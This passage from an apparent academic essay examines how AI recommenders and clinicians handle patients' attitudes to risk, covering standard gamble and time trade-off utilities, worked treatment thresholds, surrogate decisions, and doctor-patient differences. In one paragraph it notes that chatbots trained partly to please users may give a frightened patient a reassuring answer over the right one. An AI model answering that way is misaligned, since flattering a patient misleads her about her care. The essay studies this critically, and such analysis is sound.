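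Software that reports only probabilities still has this problem, because its developers must choose which outcomes to include and how to describe them. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* notes that predictive models, decision aids and chatbots can affect which information people see, how the uncertainty is framed and which recommendation appears authoritative. In Makins's case, a screen that omits the side effects makes treatment seem to have no downside, while one that describes them at length may make it seem foolish.

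If the patient does not turn the risk estimate into a decision, her doctor will. Hatherley (2025), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, observes that decision thresholds differ between clinicians. Suppose one doctor treats patients whose risk is above 7% and a colleague treats only those above 20%. Whether a patient at 10% got the drug would then depend on who was on duty. If the threshold were built into the software, she would at least get the same recommendation from either doctor's shift, and a hospital could inspect the threshold.

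Hatherley, by contrast, defended a duty to disclose the use of such software in his thesis but now rejects it, because textbooks contain values too and doctors need not tell patients about every textbook that has influenced them. He considers the software's values a negligible threat to autonomy as long as the clinician knows what they are and engages responsibly with the patient. A developer cannot ensure either condition. *Owning Decisions* points out that a system can get all the facts right and still distort a person's decision by evaluating those facts differently than the person would. A doctor who applies her own threshold to an accurate probability can distort a patient's decision in the same way.

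Often no clinician is present. About a third of American adults have used AI for health advice, according to *Your Doctor Is Being Told to Listen* (Elwyn, 2026). Someone who reads "10%" at home may ask the chatbot what to do next. Any answer it gives will reflect some attitude to risk, and its training gives little assurance that this attitude is the patient's. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) explains that developers train chatbots partly to imitate human text and partly to give answers that users like. Neither goal is the same as finding the treatment with the highest expected utility for the patient. A frightened patient might prefer a reassuring answer to one that gets her the right drug. Weisenthal adds that learning a patient's utilities may require an interactive exchange, which is difficult to automate rigorously.

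In a screening programme, even deciding whom to talk to requires a threshold, because doctors cannot discuss every woman's score with her. A developer can limit the threshold's effect by setting it low. In Makins's case, a recommender could prompt a discussion of treatment for everyone above about 6%, roughly the lowest threshold found earlier for attitudes at Buchak's limit on reasonable caution. Few patients with reasonable attitudes would then miss a treatment they wanted. The software would not have to rank the options for anyone, although its threshold would still reflect a judgement about which attitudes are reasonable.

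### The facts in dispute

Clearer facts would narrow some of these disagreements. Proxies and personal thresholds work only if someone can find out a patient's attitude to risk and that attitude lasts long enough to use. If her answers change with the wording of the questions, a stored profile is of little use, although a doctor who asks her in person may get unstable answers too.

Reporting only probabilities is safest if doctors and patients have similar attitudes to risk, because it then matters little whose threshold determines the treatment. The more their attitudes differ, the more a patient's treatment depends on how her doctor feels about risk.

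McDougall expects software that uses patients' values to give them more control over their care, while Hatherley expects it to weaken the conversations on which that control depends. Trials of decision aids offer some evidence on whether considering patients' preferences in a decision changes the care they receive.

A developer who wants to leave risk attitudes out of the software may be starting from a model that already has one. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, all four families of language model changed their medical recommendations when patients stated their values, but to different degrees. A hospital's choice of model therefore affects how much its patients' preferences will count.

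## Whether a patient's attitude to risk can be known

Software can follow a patient's attitude to risk only if somebody can find out what that attitude is. Medicine has no standard test for it, but health economists have spent decades measuring how people value states of health, and one of their two main methods also captures people's attitudes to risk. Makins points out that researchers usually treat this as a problem with the method. A recommender could also use it as information about the patient.

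### The standard gamble and the time trade-off

The standard gamble offers a person two options. She can live in a given state of health for the rest of her life, or she can take a gamble that gives her full health with probability p and otherwise kills her almost at once. If p is very high she will gamble, and if it is very low she will refuse. The interviewer varies p until she finds the two options equally good. With full health at 1 and death at 0, the expected utility of the gamble is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is just p. At the point of indifference, therefore,

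u(state) = p

Someone who would accept at most a 5% risk of death to be rid of a drug's side effects values life with those side effects at 0.95.

The time trade-off replaces the risk of death with a shorter life. The person compares ten years in the state, say, with a smaller number of years in full health, and the interviewer varies the smaller number until she is indifferent. Then

u(state) = years in full health ÷ years in the state

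If nine healthy years are as good to her as ten years with the side effects, living with the side effects has a value of 0.9. Researchers still use this method widely. Interviewers for *Health-Related Quality of Life of Patients with Epidermolysis bullosa and Carers* (2026) asked members of the British public to make ten-year trade-offs of this kind to value life with a rare skin disease.

Only the gamble involves chance. A cautious person dislikes its spread of outcomes, so she demands a higher chance of full health before she will take it, and the formula then understates how much she minds the illness. In the time trade-off she knows exactly what she will get from either option, so her attitude to risk doesn't affect her answer. Its formula is instead based on the assumption that each year of life is worth as much as any other.

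### Four thresholds for one patient

The cautious patient from the earlier table has the risk function r(q) = q². She values life with the treatment's side effects at 0.9 and life with the disabling disease at 0.3. In a standard gamble the worst outcome is death, at 0, so the gamble is worth r(p) = p² to her. She is indifferent when p² equals the utility of the state, so her answers are √0.9, or about 0.95, for the side effects and √0.3, or about 0.55, for the disease. If she values all years equally, her time trade-off answers are 0.9 and 0.3.

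A developer could put either pair of numbers into either rule for combining them:

| Source of the utilities | Side effects | Disease | Rule | Decision threshold | Advice at p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | 0.95 | 0.55 | Expected utility | 11% | Withhold |
| Standard gamble | 0.95 | 0.55 | r(q) = q² | 6% | Treat |
| Time trade-off | 0.90 | 0.30 | Expected utility | 14% | Withhold |
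| Time trade-off | 0.90 | 0.30 | r(q) = q² | 7% | Treat |

Only the last row gives the threshold she would choose for herself. Combining trade-off utilities with plain expected utility leaves out her caution. Combining gamble utilities with the function r counts it twice, so the software would recommend the drug at a 6.5% probability of disease, even though she would rather go without it.

In the first row, the patient's caution enters only through her gamble answers, since expected utility adds none, and those answers contain too little of it for this decision. They make the side effects look about half as bad as they are to her (a loss of 0.05 instead of 0.1) and the disease about two-thirds as bad (0.45 instead of 0.7). The threshold is the ratio of the two losses, so it falls from 14% to only 11%, rather than to 7%. If she really followed expected utility, 11% would be correct.

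A recommender therefore needs a record of which method produced its utilities. Without one, a table of values for health states is unsafe to use in advice about risky treatments, because the right decision rule for a given value can depend on the method that produced it.

If the developer knows r, the gamble answers are easy to correct. Wakker and Stiggelbout (1995), in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-dependent Model for Risky Choices*, proposed doing this with rank-dependent utility, an economic theory that weights chances in the same way as Buchak's rule. The true utility is then r(p) instead of p. For the cautious patient this means squaring her answers, which recovers her true utilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Wakker and Stiggelbout did not think the time trade-off avoided the problem, because they held that it lacks validity for risky decisions. The table partly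 supports their view, since trade-off utilities are accurate for her but lead to her own choice only when combined with her attitude to risk, which has to come from another source.

### Changing the bad outcome

Under expected utility theory, the value of a health state should not depend on which gamble the interviewer uses to measure it. Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues (1982) tested this with 64 patients, who judged a set of states first against a gamble between perfect health and death, and then against gambles with other health states as outcomes. Changing the gambles significantly altered the values, and the researchers concluded that the standard gamble is internally inconsistent. Later studies have often found that a state gets a higher value when the gamble's bad outcome is milder than death.

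The cautious patient would show the same pattern. If the gamble is between full health and the disabling disease, she finds it as good as the side effects when the chance of full health is 92.6%. Converting this to the usual scale with her earlier answer of 0.55 for the disease gives the side effects a value of 0.97, but she valued them at 0.95 when the bad outcome was death. Her answers contradict expected utility, even though her attitude to risk stayed the same. The result is therefore a serious problem for anyone who reads gamble answers as plain utilities, but much less of a problem for the idea that patients have a stable attitude to risk that can be measured.

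The gamble between full health and the disease is also her treatment decision, because without the drug she will have one or the other, and with it she will have the side effects. A 92.6% chance of full health is a 7.4% chance of the disease, which is her decision threshold. A system that asked her directly for the lowest chance of the disease at which she would take the drug would need neither her utilities nor her function r. But her answer would apply only to this decision, and it would be meaningful only if she could reliably tell a 7% risk from a 14% one.

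### Caution or fear of loss

Patients' answers reflect more than how they value outcomes and how cautious they are. To explain why the two methods give different values, Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, worked out how four common departures from the textbook assumptions would affect each one.

| What people do | Effect on gamble values | Effect on trade-off values |
|---|---|---|
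| Value near years more than distant ones | None | Too low |
| Give chances more or less weight than their size | Usually too high | None |
| Mind losses more than they welcome equal gains | Too high | Too high |
| Give extra weight to whatever the answer is measured in | Unclear | Too high |

Only the second row overlaps with Buchak's function r. In most experiments, people overweight chances below about 35% and underweight chances above it. Most gamble answers are well above 35%, so most are too high.

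Loss aversion, the tendency to mind losses more than gains, is harder to classify. In a trade-off interview, a person imagines already having the illness. Giving up years then feels like a loss and recovering her health like a gain, so she gives up fewer years than she otherwise would. In the standard gamble, she also imagines starting with the illness and weighs a possible death against a possible recovery, so she demands a higher chance of recovery. Both methods therefore overestimate the value of life with the illness.

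Loss aversion can produce almost the same gamble answers as caution. A second patient might give chances their exact weight but count every loss double. If she values life after treatment at 0.90 and life with the disease at 0.38, her gamble answers will be 0.95 and 0.55, the same as the cautious patient's. If she thinks of herself as healthy now, the side effects and the disease are both losses, so doubling both leaves her treatment threshold at about 16%. The two patients therefore need different advice at a 10% probability of disease, when the cautious patient wants the drug and the loss-averse one doesn't.

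Asking both gamble and trade-off questions could distinguish the cautious patient from the loss-averse one. The cautious patient's trade-off answers are 0.9 and 0.3, which are lower than her gamble answers. If years are all worth the same to the loss-averse patient, her trade-off answers match her gamble answers of 0.95 and 0.55, because giving up years frightens her as much as risking them. The disagreement between the two methods, which economists have tried for decades to eliminate, could therefore be used to measure risk attitude.

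### How large the gap is

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, used both methods on 99 Dutch students and also measured each student's loss aversion, weighting of chances and valuation of future years. The students imagined falling ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. These are the average values for three states of health, before and after correction for all three influences:

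| State of health | Trade-off | Gamble | Corrected trade-off | Corrected gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Middle | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Worst | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Gamble values were higher for every state by about 0.1, as in most earlier studies. After correction the differences were no longer statistically significant.

If caution alone explained the gap, a risk function of the form r(q) = q^k would fit the uncorrected averages very well, because the power k that turns the gamble value into the trade-off value is nearly the same for all three states. It is 1.42 for the mildest, 1.44 for the middle one and 1.43 for the worst. In Makins's case, a patient with that function would have a threshold of about 10%. But three averages are little evidence about any individual, and the same students' individual measurements varied much more.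 When weighing chances of a gain, 56 students followed the usual pattern of overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones, while 41 did the reverse. About 72% were loss averse, and the median student counted a loss as twice as important as an equal gain.

The agreement after correction doesn't show that the corrected values are right, either. Suppose a drug leaves patients in the mildest of the three states but cures a disease that would leave them in the worst. Under expected utility, the uncorrected values give a decision threshold of 52% from the gamble and 55% from the trade-off, while the corrected values give 73% and 70%. The correction changes the advice much more than the choice of method does. Lipman and colleagues themselves found the corrected values surprisingly low, with 0.49 for a state that the official Dutch figures put at 0.88.

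The formula used for the correction matters too. When the researchers replaced their flexible measurements with a standard equation for how people weigh chances, a gap of about 0.1 remained. That equation has a single parameter, which many studies set at 0.61 without measuring it. These students' median for gains was 0.92. If the equation is used as the function r in Makins's case, the threshold is about 2% with 0.61 and 12% with 0.92. A developer who copied the usual value could make the software far more cautious than its patients.

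### Which method is closer to the truth

Bleichrodt suggested that the errors in the time trade-off may roughly cancel, since some push values up and others push them down. Doctor, Bleichrodt and Lin (2010), in *Health Utility Bias*, found some support for this in 27 studies that had also used a rating scale, on which people score each state. A person's score depends heavily on which other states are on the list, but the reviewers expected those distortions to average out over many studies. Trade-off values did not differ significantly from the ratings. Gamble values were clearly higher than the ratings, by 0.23 standard deviations, until the reviewers corrected them for loss aversion and the weighting of chances. The comparison assumes that rating scales have no consistent error of their own, which Doctor and colleagues admit may be false.

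In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (2004), van Osch, Wakker and colleagues argue that trade-off values are also too high. They asked 45 healthy people to value six states of rheumatoid arthritis. A preference for nearer years, the only influence that should have lowered the trade-off values, was too weak to offset the influences that raised them. The trade-off values were also higher than the gamble values after the gamble values had been corrected in the way the researchers thought best justified. The Dutch students' results also suggest that trade-off values are too high, since correcting their answers for loss aversion alone lowered the value of the mildest state from 0.67 to 0.54.

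The correction for nearer years can put back the attitude to risk that the time trade-off kept out. Van Osch and colleagues estimated how people value length of life by asking them to gamble with it, for example by finding the certain lifespan that was as good as an even chance of a full life or death within a week. They analysed the answers as if everyone followed expected utility. The cautious patient, who values all her years equally, would accept a quarter of her life expectancy in place of that gamble, because r(0.5) is 0.25. The analyst would wrongly conclude that she cares much less about distant years, and would adjust her trade-off answers from 0.9 and 0.3 to 0.95 and 0.55, which are exactly her gamble answers. Other researchers have since developed a correction that uses no gambles, which a recommender should prefer.

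A health service that needs average values could use patients' answers if the errors cancelled out across the population. But a recommender advises one person at a time, and Bleichrodt acknowledges that the errors in an individual's answers may not follow the average pattern.

### What to correct and what to respect

Bleichrodt regards three of the four influences he studied as biases that advice should leave out: the unequal weighting of chances, loss aversion, and the extra weight people give to whatever their answer is measured in. He does so because he considered expected utility the only serious theory of how people should choose. Buchak disputes that. If she is right, a system that corrects a cautious patient's weighting of chances replaces the patient's own attitude to risk with a risk-neutral one. Lipman and colleagues avoid the issue by calling any departure from the standard model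 a "bias" without claiming that it is irrational.

I think a recommender should respect the patient's weighting of chances, at least provisionally, and correct where it can for loss aversion and for the extra attention she gives to whatever unit the interviewer uses. That extra attention is an artifact of the questionnaire. Loss aversion is less clear-cut, since a patient may really suffer more from losing something than from never having had it. But its effect depends on her starting point and can change direction when the question is reworded, which makes it a poor basis for choosing a treatment. According to Bleichrodt, if the interviewer reversed the trade-off and asked how many years of illness would be as good as a fixed number of healthy ones, loss aversion would make the illness look worse instead of better.

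A patient's starting point can also change when she falls ill. A healthy woman thinks of the disabling disease as a loss. After a year with it, she may think of it as normal and of a cure as a gain. Loss aversion would then change her answers even if her outcome values and her function r stayed the same, so a clinic that measured her attitude before the illness could not assume it still applied. This is largely untested, because most of the experiments described here asked healthy people to imagine being ill.

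### Whether people give the same answer twice

*Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D* (2020) repeated a standard gamble interview with 21 people in Lebanon after three or four weeks. The average answer changed by less than 0.01. The reliability of individual answers was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement, just under the usual standard for comparing groups. Six of the 21 people reversed their ranking of the two worst health states.

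A rough calculation suggests that a reliability of 0.67 is too low for this purpose. If people differed from one another about as much as the Dutch students did, a person's answer would typically differ by about 0.14 from her own long-run average, but the cautious patient's attitude raises her answer for the side effects by only 0.05. The Lebanese figure is also probably an overestimate, because it pools answers about eight states, and a person's repeated answers agree partly because some states are plainly worse than others.

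A German study found a sharper contrast between stable group averages and unstable individual answers. Moolla, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach*, tested an online survey that builds a set of utilities for each person by asking directly how much nine aspects of life matter, such as pain, mobility and loneliness. Of the 220 people in the analysis, only 42% named the same aspect as most important two weeks later. Agreement between the two rounds was lowest, at 0.12, for the step that places all the answers on the scale from death to full health. The group averages were similar in both rounds.

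The patients in the sample, who had diabetes or rheumatic disease, gave answers that agreed poorly with their earlier ones on eight of the nine weights, compared with three for the general public. The patients were also older, so illness may not explain the difference. The survey contains no gambles and doesn't measure attitudes to risk. But a system that estimates r from a patient's choices needs her outcome values first, and if those are unstable, the error will carry over into r.

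The answers also depend on details of the question. Matza, Boye and colleagues (2015), in *The time horizon matters*, had members of the British public value three states of osteoarthritis by both methods, once assuming ten years to live and once assuming their own life expectancy. The values tended to be lower with life expectancy. *Is episodic future thinking effective in mitigating the influence of time preference* (2025) describes an attempt to prevent people from undervaluing distant years, instead of correcting for it afterwards. Before the interview, some of the 150 British participants spent time imagining their lives in 10 to 20 years, but this made no significant difference.

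#### People who will not play

Some people refuse to make the trade-offs or gambles used to measure attitude to risk. Two of the Dutch students would not give up any years of life for better health, so the researchers had to exclude them. Van Osch and colleagues excluded a participant whose objection to gambles over length of life was that "God decides what will happen, not I." Doctor and colleagues left out trade-offs over five years or less, because people are known to be unwilling to give up time when they have so little.

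A program that takes such a refusal literally gives the state a utility of 1. If a patient will trade nothing to avoid the drug's side effects, the program counts them as no loss to her and recommends the drug at any probability of disease above zero. If she also refuses to trade anything to avoid the disease, both losses are zero and the threshold is undefined. She may be extremely cautious, or she may just object to bargaining with her life. Researchers can drop such patients from an experiment, but a clinic still has to treat them. The software should prompt her to say which reason applies, or leave risk out of its advice to her.

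### Choice experiments

In a discrete choice experiment, a person chooses repeatedly between two treatments with different benefits, side effects and risks, and doesn't have to find a point of indifference. A statistical model then estimates from these choices how much weight each feature carries. Yu and colleagues list this method, the gamble and the trade-off as sources of utilities for medical AI, and note that applying a group's values to an individual raises a problem of autonomy.

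These experiments often describe risks as percentages, so they can show how much of one risk a person will accept to avoid another. The cautious patient's choices would show that the drug's side effects are as bad for her as a 7.4% chance of the disease. But a risk-neutral patient who minded the side effects only about half as much would make the same trade. The experiment therefore measures a patient's threshold but doesn't show whether it comes from caution or from how she values the outcomes.

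To separate the two, the questions have to cover a wide range of probabilities. For a risk-neutral person, reducing the chance of the disease from 10% to zero is worth as much as reducing it from 60% to 50%. For the cautious patient, the reduction to zero is worth about twice as much, because it raises r by 0.19 and the other reduction raises it by 0.09. The simplest model to fit assumes that each percentage point counts equally, so it cannot detect her attitude.

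The other difficulty is precision. One person can answer only so many questions before she tires, and a dozen or so choices are usually enough to estimate the weights for a large group but not for her alone. Direct questions can supply some of the missing information. Moolla and colleagues report that in an earlier British study, values from their kind of survey correctly predicted 78% of the choices held back for testing, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. That is a respectable result for predicting choices between health states, but it does not show whether the values could predict choices between risks.

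### Questionnaires about risk

The simplest approach is to ask people how willing they are to take risks, as in the questionnaire that Birch and colleagues suggest for breast screening. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled data from 579,114 people on 358 measures of attitudes to risk in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. They compared people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks, reports of how often they do risky things, and behavioural tasks such as choosing between lotteries. Both kinds of self-report were more stable over time than the tasks, although the pattern varied with age and the area of life.

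The standard gamble and the choice experiment resemble the behavioural tasks, which produce numbers a recommender's formula can use but are less stable than self-descriptions. A statement such as "I'm careful about my health" may hold for years, but no calculation turns it into a threshold of 7% instead of 10%. Its stability may come partly from people remembering how they like to describe themselves.

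Bagaïni and colleagues also found that different measures of risk attitude agree poorly, and questioned whether the measures capture the same thing. A woman who calls herself cautious may choose the riskier of two lotteries, so software that inferred one result from the other would often be wrong. The finding counts against using one general risk score for a patient in every clinic. It is a weaker objection to asking her about the decision at hand, which doesn't assume that she has a single attitude to every kind of risk.

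Yu and colleagues add that formal methods take a long time and mostly work in controlled studies, where people are not facing a real decision. Still, a recommender seldom needs a precise figure. In Makins's case, even a very noisy estimate of the patient's attitude to risk would be enough if the probability of disease were 2% or 40%. At 10%, current methods could easily lead to the wrong advice, and a doctor or program would do better to ask the patient directly what she would choose and check that her answer stays the same when the risk is worded differently.

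### Patients who cannot answer

None of this helps if the patient is unconscious or too confused to answer. Some people leave written instructions, but *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues, 2020) reports that only about 30% of American adults plan their future care. For the rest, the decision often falls to a relative or friend, who is supposed to choose as the patient would have.

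Relatives are only moderately good at predicting what a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which surrogates guessed a patient's wishes in hypothetical situations. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them as surrogates or had discussed those wishes with them beforehand. McElfresh and colleagues say that surrogates usually err towards keeping the patient alive for as long as possible. If so, a relative's guess may reflect fear of losing the patient more than the patient's attitude to risk.

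Rid and Wendler have proposed supplementing relatives' judgement with the patient preference predictor mentioned earlier, which relies on what similar people prefer. To see the statistical case for it, suppose 80% of women like the unconscious patient would take the drug at a 10% probability of disease. Someone who always guessed that the patient wanted it would be right 80% of the time. Now suppose her husband says she would refuse, and that he is right 68% of the time, whether she would want the drug or not. The chance that she would want it is still about 65%, so a program built only for accuracy would overrule him.

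Many people will find that disturbing, partly because the husband may know something particular about her that no survey of similar women includes, such as how she reacted to an earlier drug. The calculation assumes his judgment is only of average accuracy. It would be better for the system to show him the figure and ask what makes her different. If he has a specific reason, his answer should count for much more than 68% suggests.

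McElfresh and colleagues explore the idea through an imaginary program, CareDecider, which a patient appoints as her healthcare proxy. The patient, a middle-aged woman, is in a coma after a car accident, with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had told the program that she was strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users had said they would want life-sustaining treatment in any circumstances. Using this and other factors, CareDecider predicts with 94% confidence that she would want it too. The researchers considered such a program already technically feasible in 2020. They worried that it might make decisions its users had never thought about, and that it would serve people badly if their group was poorly represented in its data.

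The program would also reveal little about attitudes to risk. Its users say what they want "no matter the circumstances", so their answers don't show how they would respond to different odds. Records of real treatment choices also provide limited evidence. In Makins's case, only decisions made when the probability of disease is between about 7% and 14% distinguish a cautious patient from a risk-neutral one, and a hospital's records may contain few such decisions.

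Earp and colleagues (2024) propose training a language model on material such as a patient's emails, social media posts and medical records to estimate what she in particular would choose. This answers the complaint that population predictors treat her as a typical member of a group. However, most of what she has written about risk will concern things like money, travel or perhaps sport, rather than medical treatment. Bagaïni and colleagues found low agreement between measures of risk attitude, so it is doubtful that a taste for mountaineering would help much in predicting whether she would take a drug to avoid a one in ten chance of disability. The model could still write a convincing account of her reasons, which her family might find hard to argue with and nobody could check against what she would have said.

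The second program that McElfresh and colleagues imagine, PrefList, seems more promising. It uses similar predictions, but only to decide which questions to ask while the patient can still answer, and doctors see only her replies. For example, it asks a 73-year-old man whose lung cancer is in remission whether his wishes would change if he had a year to live, or a month. A program like this could ask about risk where the answer would be most informative, such as whether a patient would accept unpleasant side effects to avoid a one in ten chance of a disabling disease. Biased data could still lead it to ask some groups unhelpful questions, but a poor question does less harm than a wrong decision made in the patient's name. The program can't help a patient who arrives unconscious and has never used it. If her relatives know nothing relevant either, her doctor has to fall back on a default.

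## How far doctors and patients differ over risk

A doctor who doesn't know how a patient feels about risk may use her own attitude instead, which does little harm if the patient's is similar. Many studies have compared the "risk preferences" of doctors and patients, but they do not all measure the same thing.

In some studies, the options differ only in the odds and amounts of a single good, such as days of full health, so the answers mostly reflect people's attitude to risk. More often, researchers ask how much of one harm a person would accept to avoid another, or what chance of side effects they would accept for a longer life. These answers reflect both the person's attitude to risk and how much they value each outcome.

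### The same gamble for both groups

Galizzi, Miraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Doctor-patient differences in risk and time preferences*, gave the same choices to 300 outpatients and 67 doctors at an Athens hospital. Treatment A gave either 200 or 160 days in full health, and treatment B gave either 385 or 10. Participants chose between them in nine rows. Both treatments had a 10% chance of their better result in the first row, and that chance rose by ten percentage points with each row. A risk-neutral person chooses A for four rows and switches to B at the fifth, because B's average is higher from there on. More cautious people switch later. The cautious patient from the earlier tables, with r(q) = q², would switch at the seventh row and the risk-inclined one at the third, if both value every healthy day equally.

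On average, the patients switched at row 5.06 and the doctors at row 5.03. A rough calculation from the spread of the answers suggests that the true averages could differ by up to about 0.6 of a row in either direction. With money, however, the doctors were more cautious than the patients.

Patients often differed from their own doctors in risk tolerance, although the average gap between the two groups was only 0.03. Patients at these clinics saw the first available doctor, so they were paired by chance. Among the patients Galizzi and colleagues could match to their doctor, only 19.5% switched at the same row as the doctor, and 55.3% switched at least two rows away. Two rows separate the cautious patient from a risk-neutral one. Some of the mismatch must be noise, but there is clearly a lot of real disagreement too.

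Kasahara, Kato and Goto (2025), in *Difference in time and risk preferences*, gave the same list online to 226 physicians and 243 members of the public in Japan, with a similar mix of ages and genders. The physicians switched at 7.82 on average and the public at 7.59, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation that could easily be due to chance. The public sample was not a sample of patients, and the study excluded the 13% of physicians and 17% of the public who switched back from B to A at least once. Still, this is the second study using the list to find no clear gap in attitudes to risk in health. Both Japanese groups were far more cautious than both Greek ones. Attitudes may differ between the countries, or people may answer an online form differently from a questionnaire in a waiting room.

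### A chance of long survival

People with advanced cancer may view risk differently than people in a general outpatient clinic do. In *Patient Versus Physician Valuation of Durable Survival Gains*, Shafrin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) surveyed 165 patients with advanced lung cancer or melanoma and 98 oncologists. Respondents chose between a treatment that gives everyone the same survival time and one with which some patients live for many years and others die much sooner. Among the lung cancer patients, 65.5% chose the variable treatment, compared with 40.8% of the doctors. For melanoma, the figures were 63.0% and 29.7%.

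Shafrin and colleagues then varied the fixed survival time until each person found the two treatments equally good. For lung cancer, the variable treatment gave an average of 30 months. Patients valued it as much as a certain 41.6 months, and doctors as much as a certain 29. Zaim and colleagues report that these answers fit utility functions in which survival time is raised to the power 1.39 for patients and 0.97 for doctors. Under those functions, an even chance of five years or nothing is worth about 36 certain months to the patient and 29 to the doctor, who is close to risk-neutral.

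This gap reflects attitudes to the spread of outcomes, since the comparison did not involve side effects. On the blog Healthcare Economist, Shafrin suggests that the result may differ from the one in Athens because the Greek clinics did not include oncology, the countries differ, and Galizzi and colleagues never offered a certain result as an option. The illness itself is also a plausible explanation, since the American adults surveyed by Mulligan and colleagues became risk-seeking when they imagined poor health. But the oncologists considered the same bleak prognosis and did not become risk-seeking, so perhaps people do so only when the prognosis is their own.

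Some patients may also not have believed the odds. In *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a systematic review of 37 studies, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) note that patients may expect to do better than average. A patient who expects to be among the long survivors can choose the treatment with more variable outcomes without being risk-seeking. A recommender that inferred from this choice that she was risk-seeking would be wrong, and might suggest risky treatments when she had no such confidence in the outcome.

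The contrast with doctors is also less clear than Shafrin's figures suggest. In *Preferences for Survival in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* (2017), a choice experiment, oncologists strongly preferred treatments with longer best-case survival when expected survival, worst-case survival and side effects were equal. Like patients, they seem to value the hope of an exceptional result, at least when it doesn't reduce expected survival.

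### An operation that might kill

McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery offered a better chance than radiation of surviving five years, and perhaps a longer life on average, but it carried a risk of immediate death. The patients were very reluctant to take that risk. When McNeil and colleagues combined the patients' attitudes with survival data for both treatments, radiation came out as the better choice for several of them.

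Suppose an operation kills 10% of patients immediately and gives the others exactly five more years, while radiation gives everyone 4.2 years. A doctor who compares five-year survival sees 90% for the operation and zero for radiation. The averages are much closer, at 4.5 years for the operation and 4.2 for radiation. For a patient who values all years equally and has the cautious function r(q) = q², the operation is worth only 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 years, so radiation is the better choice for her.

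The interviews do not establish that the real patients were cautious in Buchak's sense. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* (1982) describes the procedure as measuring preferences for length of life. Someone who cares most about the next two years, perhaps to see a child finish school, would also avoid an operation that might kill her tomorrow, even if she was risk-neutral. McNeil and colleagues interviewed no doctors for comparison, but they showed that choosing treatments by five-year survival, a common yardstick, can lead to an operation that a particular patient has good reason to refuse.

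A colorectal cancer study by Solomon and colleagues, included in Zhang and colleagues' review, compares the risk of death that patients and doctors would accept. In a standard gamble, patients would accept a 2.7% risk to avoid a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen for waste), while doctors would accept 9.5%. Patients also accepted less risk than doctors in the other three comparisons. In the time trade-off, however, the patients' figure for avoiding a colostomy was higher than the doctors', at 17.2% against 13.4%. The patients therefore seem to mind a colostomy more than the doctors do but would risk less to avoid it, which makes them look more cautious. This evidence is shaky because one of the four trade-off comparisons went the other way, and because the review labels the trade-off answers as mortality risks, which a time trade-off does not measure.

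So patients may fear immediate death from treatment more than doctors do, and still be more willing to gamble on how long they survive. These attitudes are compatible, since McNeil's patients had operable tumours and could lose years they otherwise had a good chance of living, whereas Shafrin's had advanced disease and less to lose.

Wording can change the answers too. McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked patients, students and physicians to choose between surgery and radiation, and varied how they described the outcomes. All three groups, including the physicians, found surgery considerably more attractive when the question gave the probability of living rather than the probability of dying. An apparent gap between doctors and patients may therefore come from the wording if the two groups saw different versions of the question.

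### Side effects against longer life

Most comparisons of doctors and patients in cancer care concern trade-offs. Zhang and colleagues conclude from their review that patients give more weight to the benefits of treatment than doctors do, and accept a higher risk of side effects. In *Trading treatment toxicity for survival in locally advanced non-small cell lung cancer*, 60% of the patients would consider adding chemotherapy to radiation if it raised three-year survival by ten percentage points, but only 15% of the clinic's staff would.

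The review's counts only partly support its conclusion. In the choice experiments, patients and doctors ranked 20 measures of benefit differently, and patients ranked 11 of them higher, about what chance would produce. Doctors ranked 25 of 38 side effects higher than patients did, which is a more lopsided split, although many of the 38 come from the same few experiments.

In some studies in the review, by contrast, physicians were more willing than patients to accept harsh treatment. Krammer and Heinzerling asked 30 German melanoma patients and 30 physicians to choose between 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects and 8 weeks with mild ones. Among the physicians, 83% chose the 16 weeks, compared with 56% of the patients. In another German melanoma study, 60% of physicians but 30% of patients would agree to a treatment with many side effects and a very low prospect of prolonging life.

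A Spanish experiment on advanced kidney cancer also found doctors more willing to accept side effects. In *Preferences for Renal Cell Carcinoma Pharmacological Treatment*, Fernández, Lázaro-Quintela and colleagues (2022) asked 105 patients and 67 oncologists to choose between treatments that differed in survival, serious side effects, quality of life, cost and how patients take them. For one extra month of survival, the oncologists would accept an increase of 4.2 percentage points in the risk of serious side effects, and the patients would accept 3.0. Survival accounted for 55% of the weight in the oncologists' choices and 44% in the patients'. Quality of life accounted for 18% of the weight for oncologists and about 35% for patients.

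These figures do not show that the oncologists were more willing to take risks. Their choices implied that they disliked each percentage point of side-effect risk slightly more than the patients did, but valued an extra month of life almost twice as much relative to the other features. The analysis counted every percentage point of risk equally, so it could not have detected caution.

The patients' history may also matter, because they had been living with the diagnosis for more than six years on average and knew what treatment was like. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who have come through a treatment tend to favour it afterwards, partly to make peace with their choice. A survey of such patients may reveal little about what people want when they first face the decision.

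### Strokes prevented and bleeds accepted

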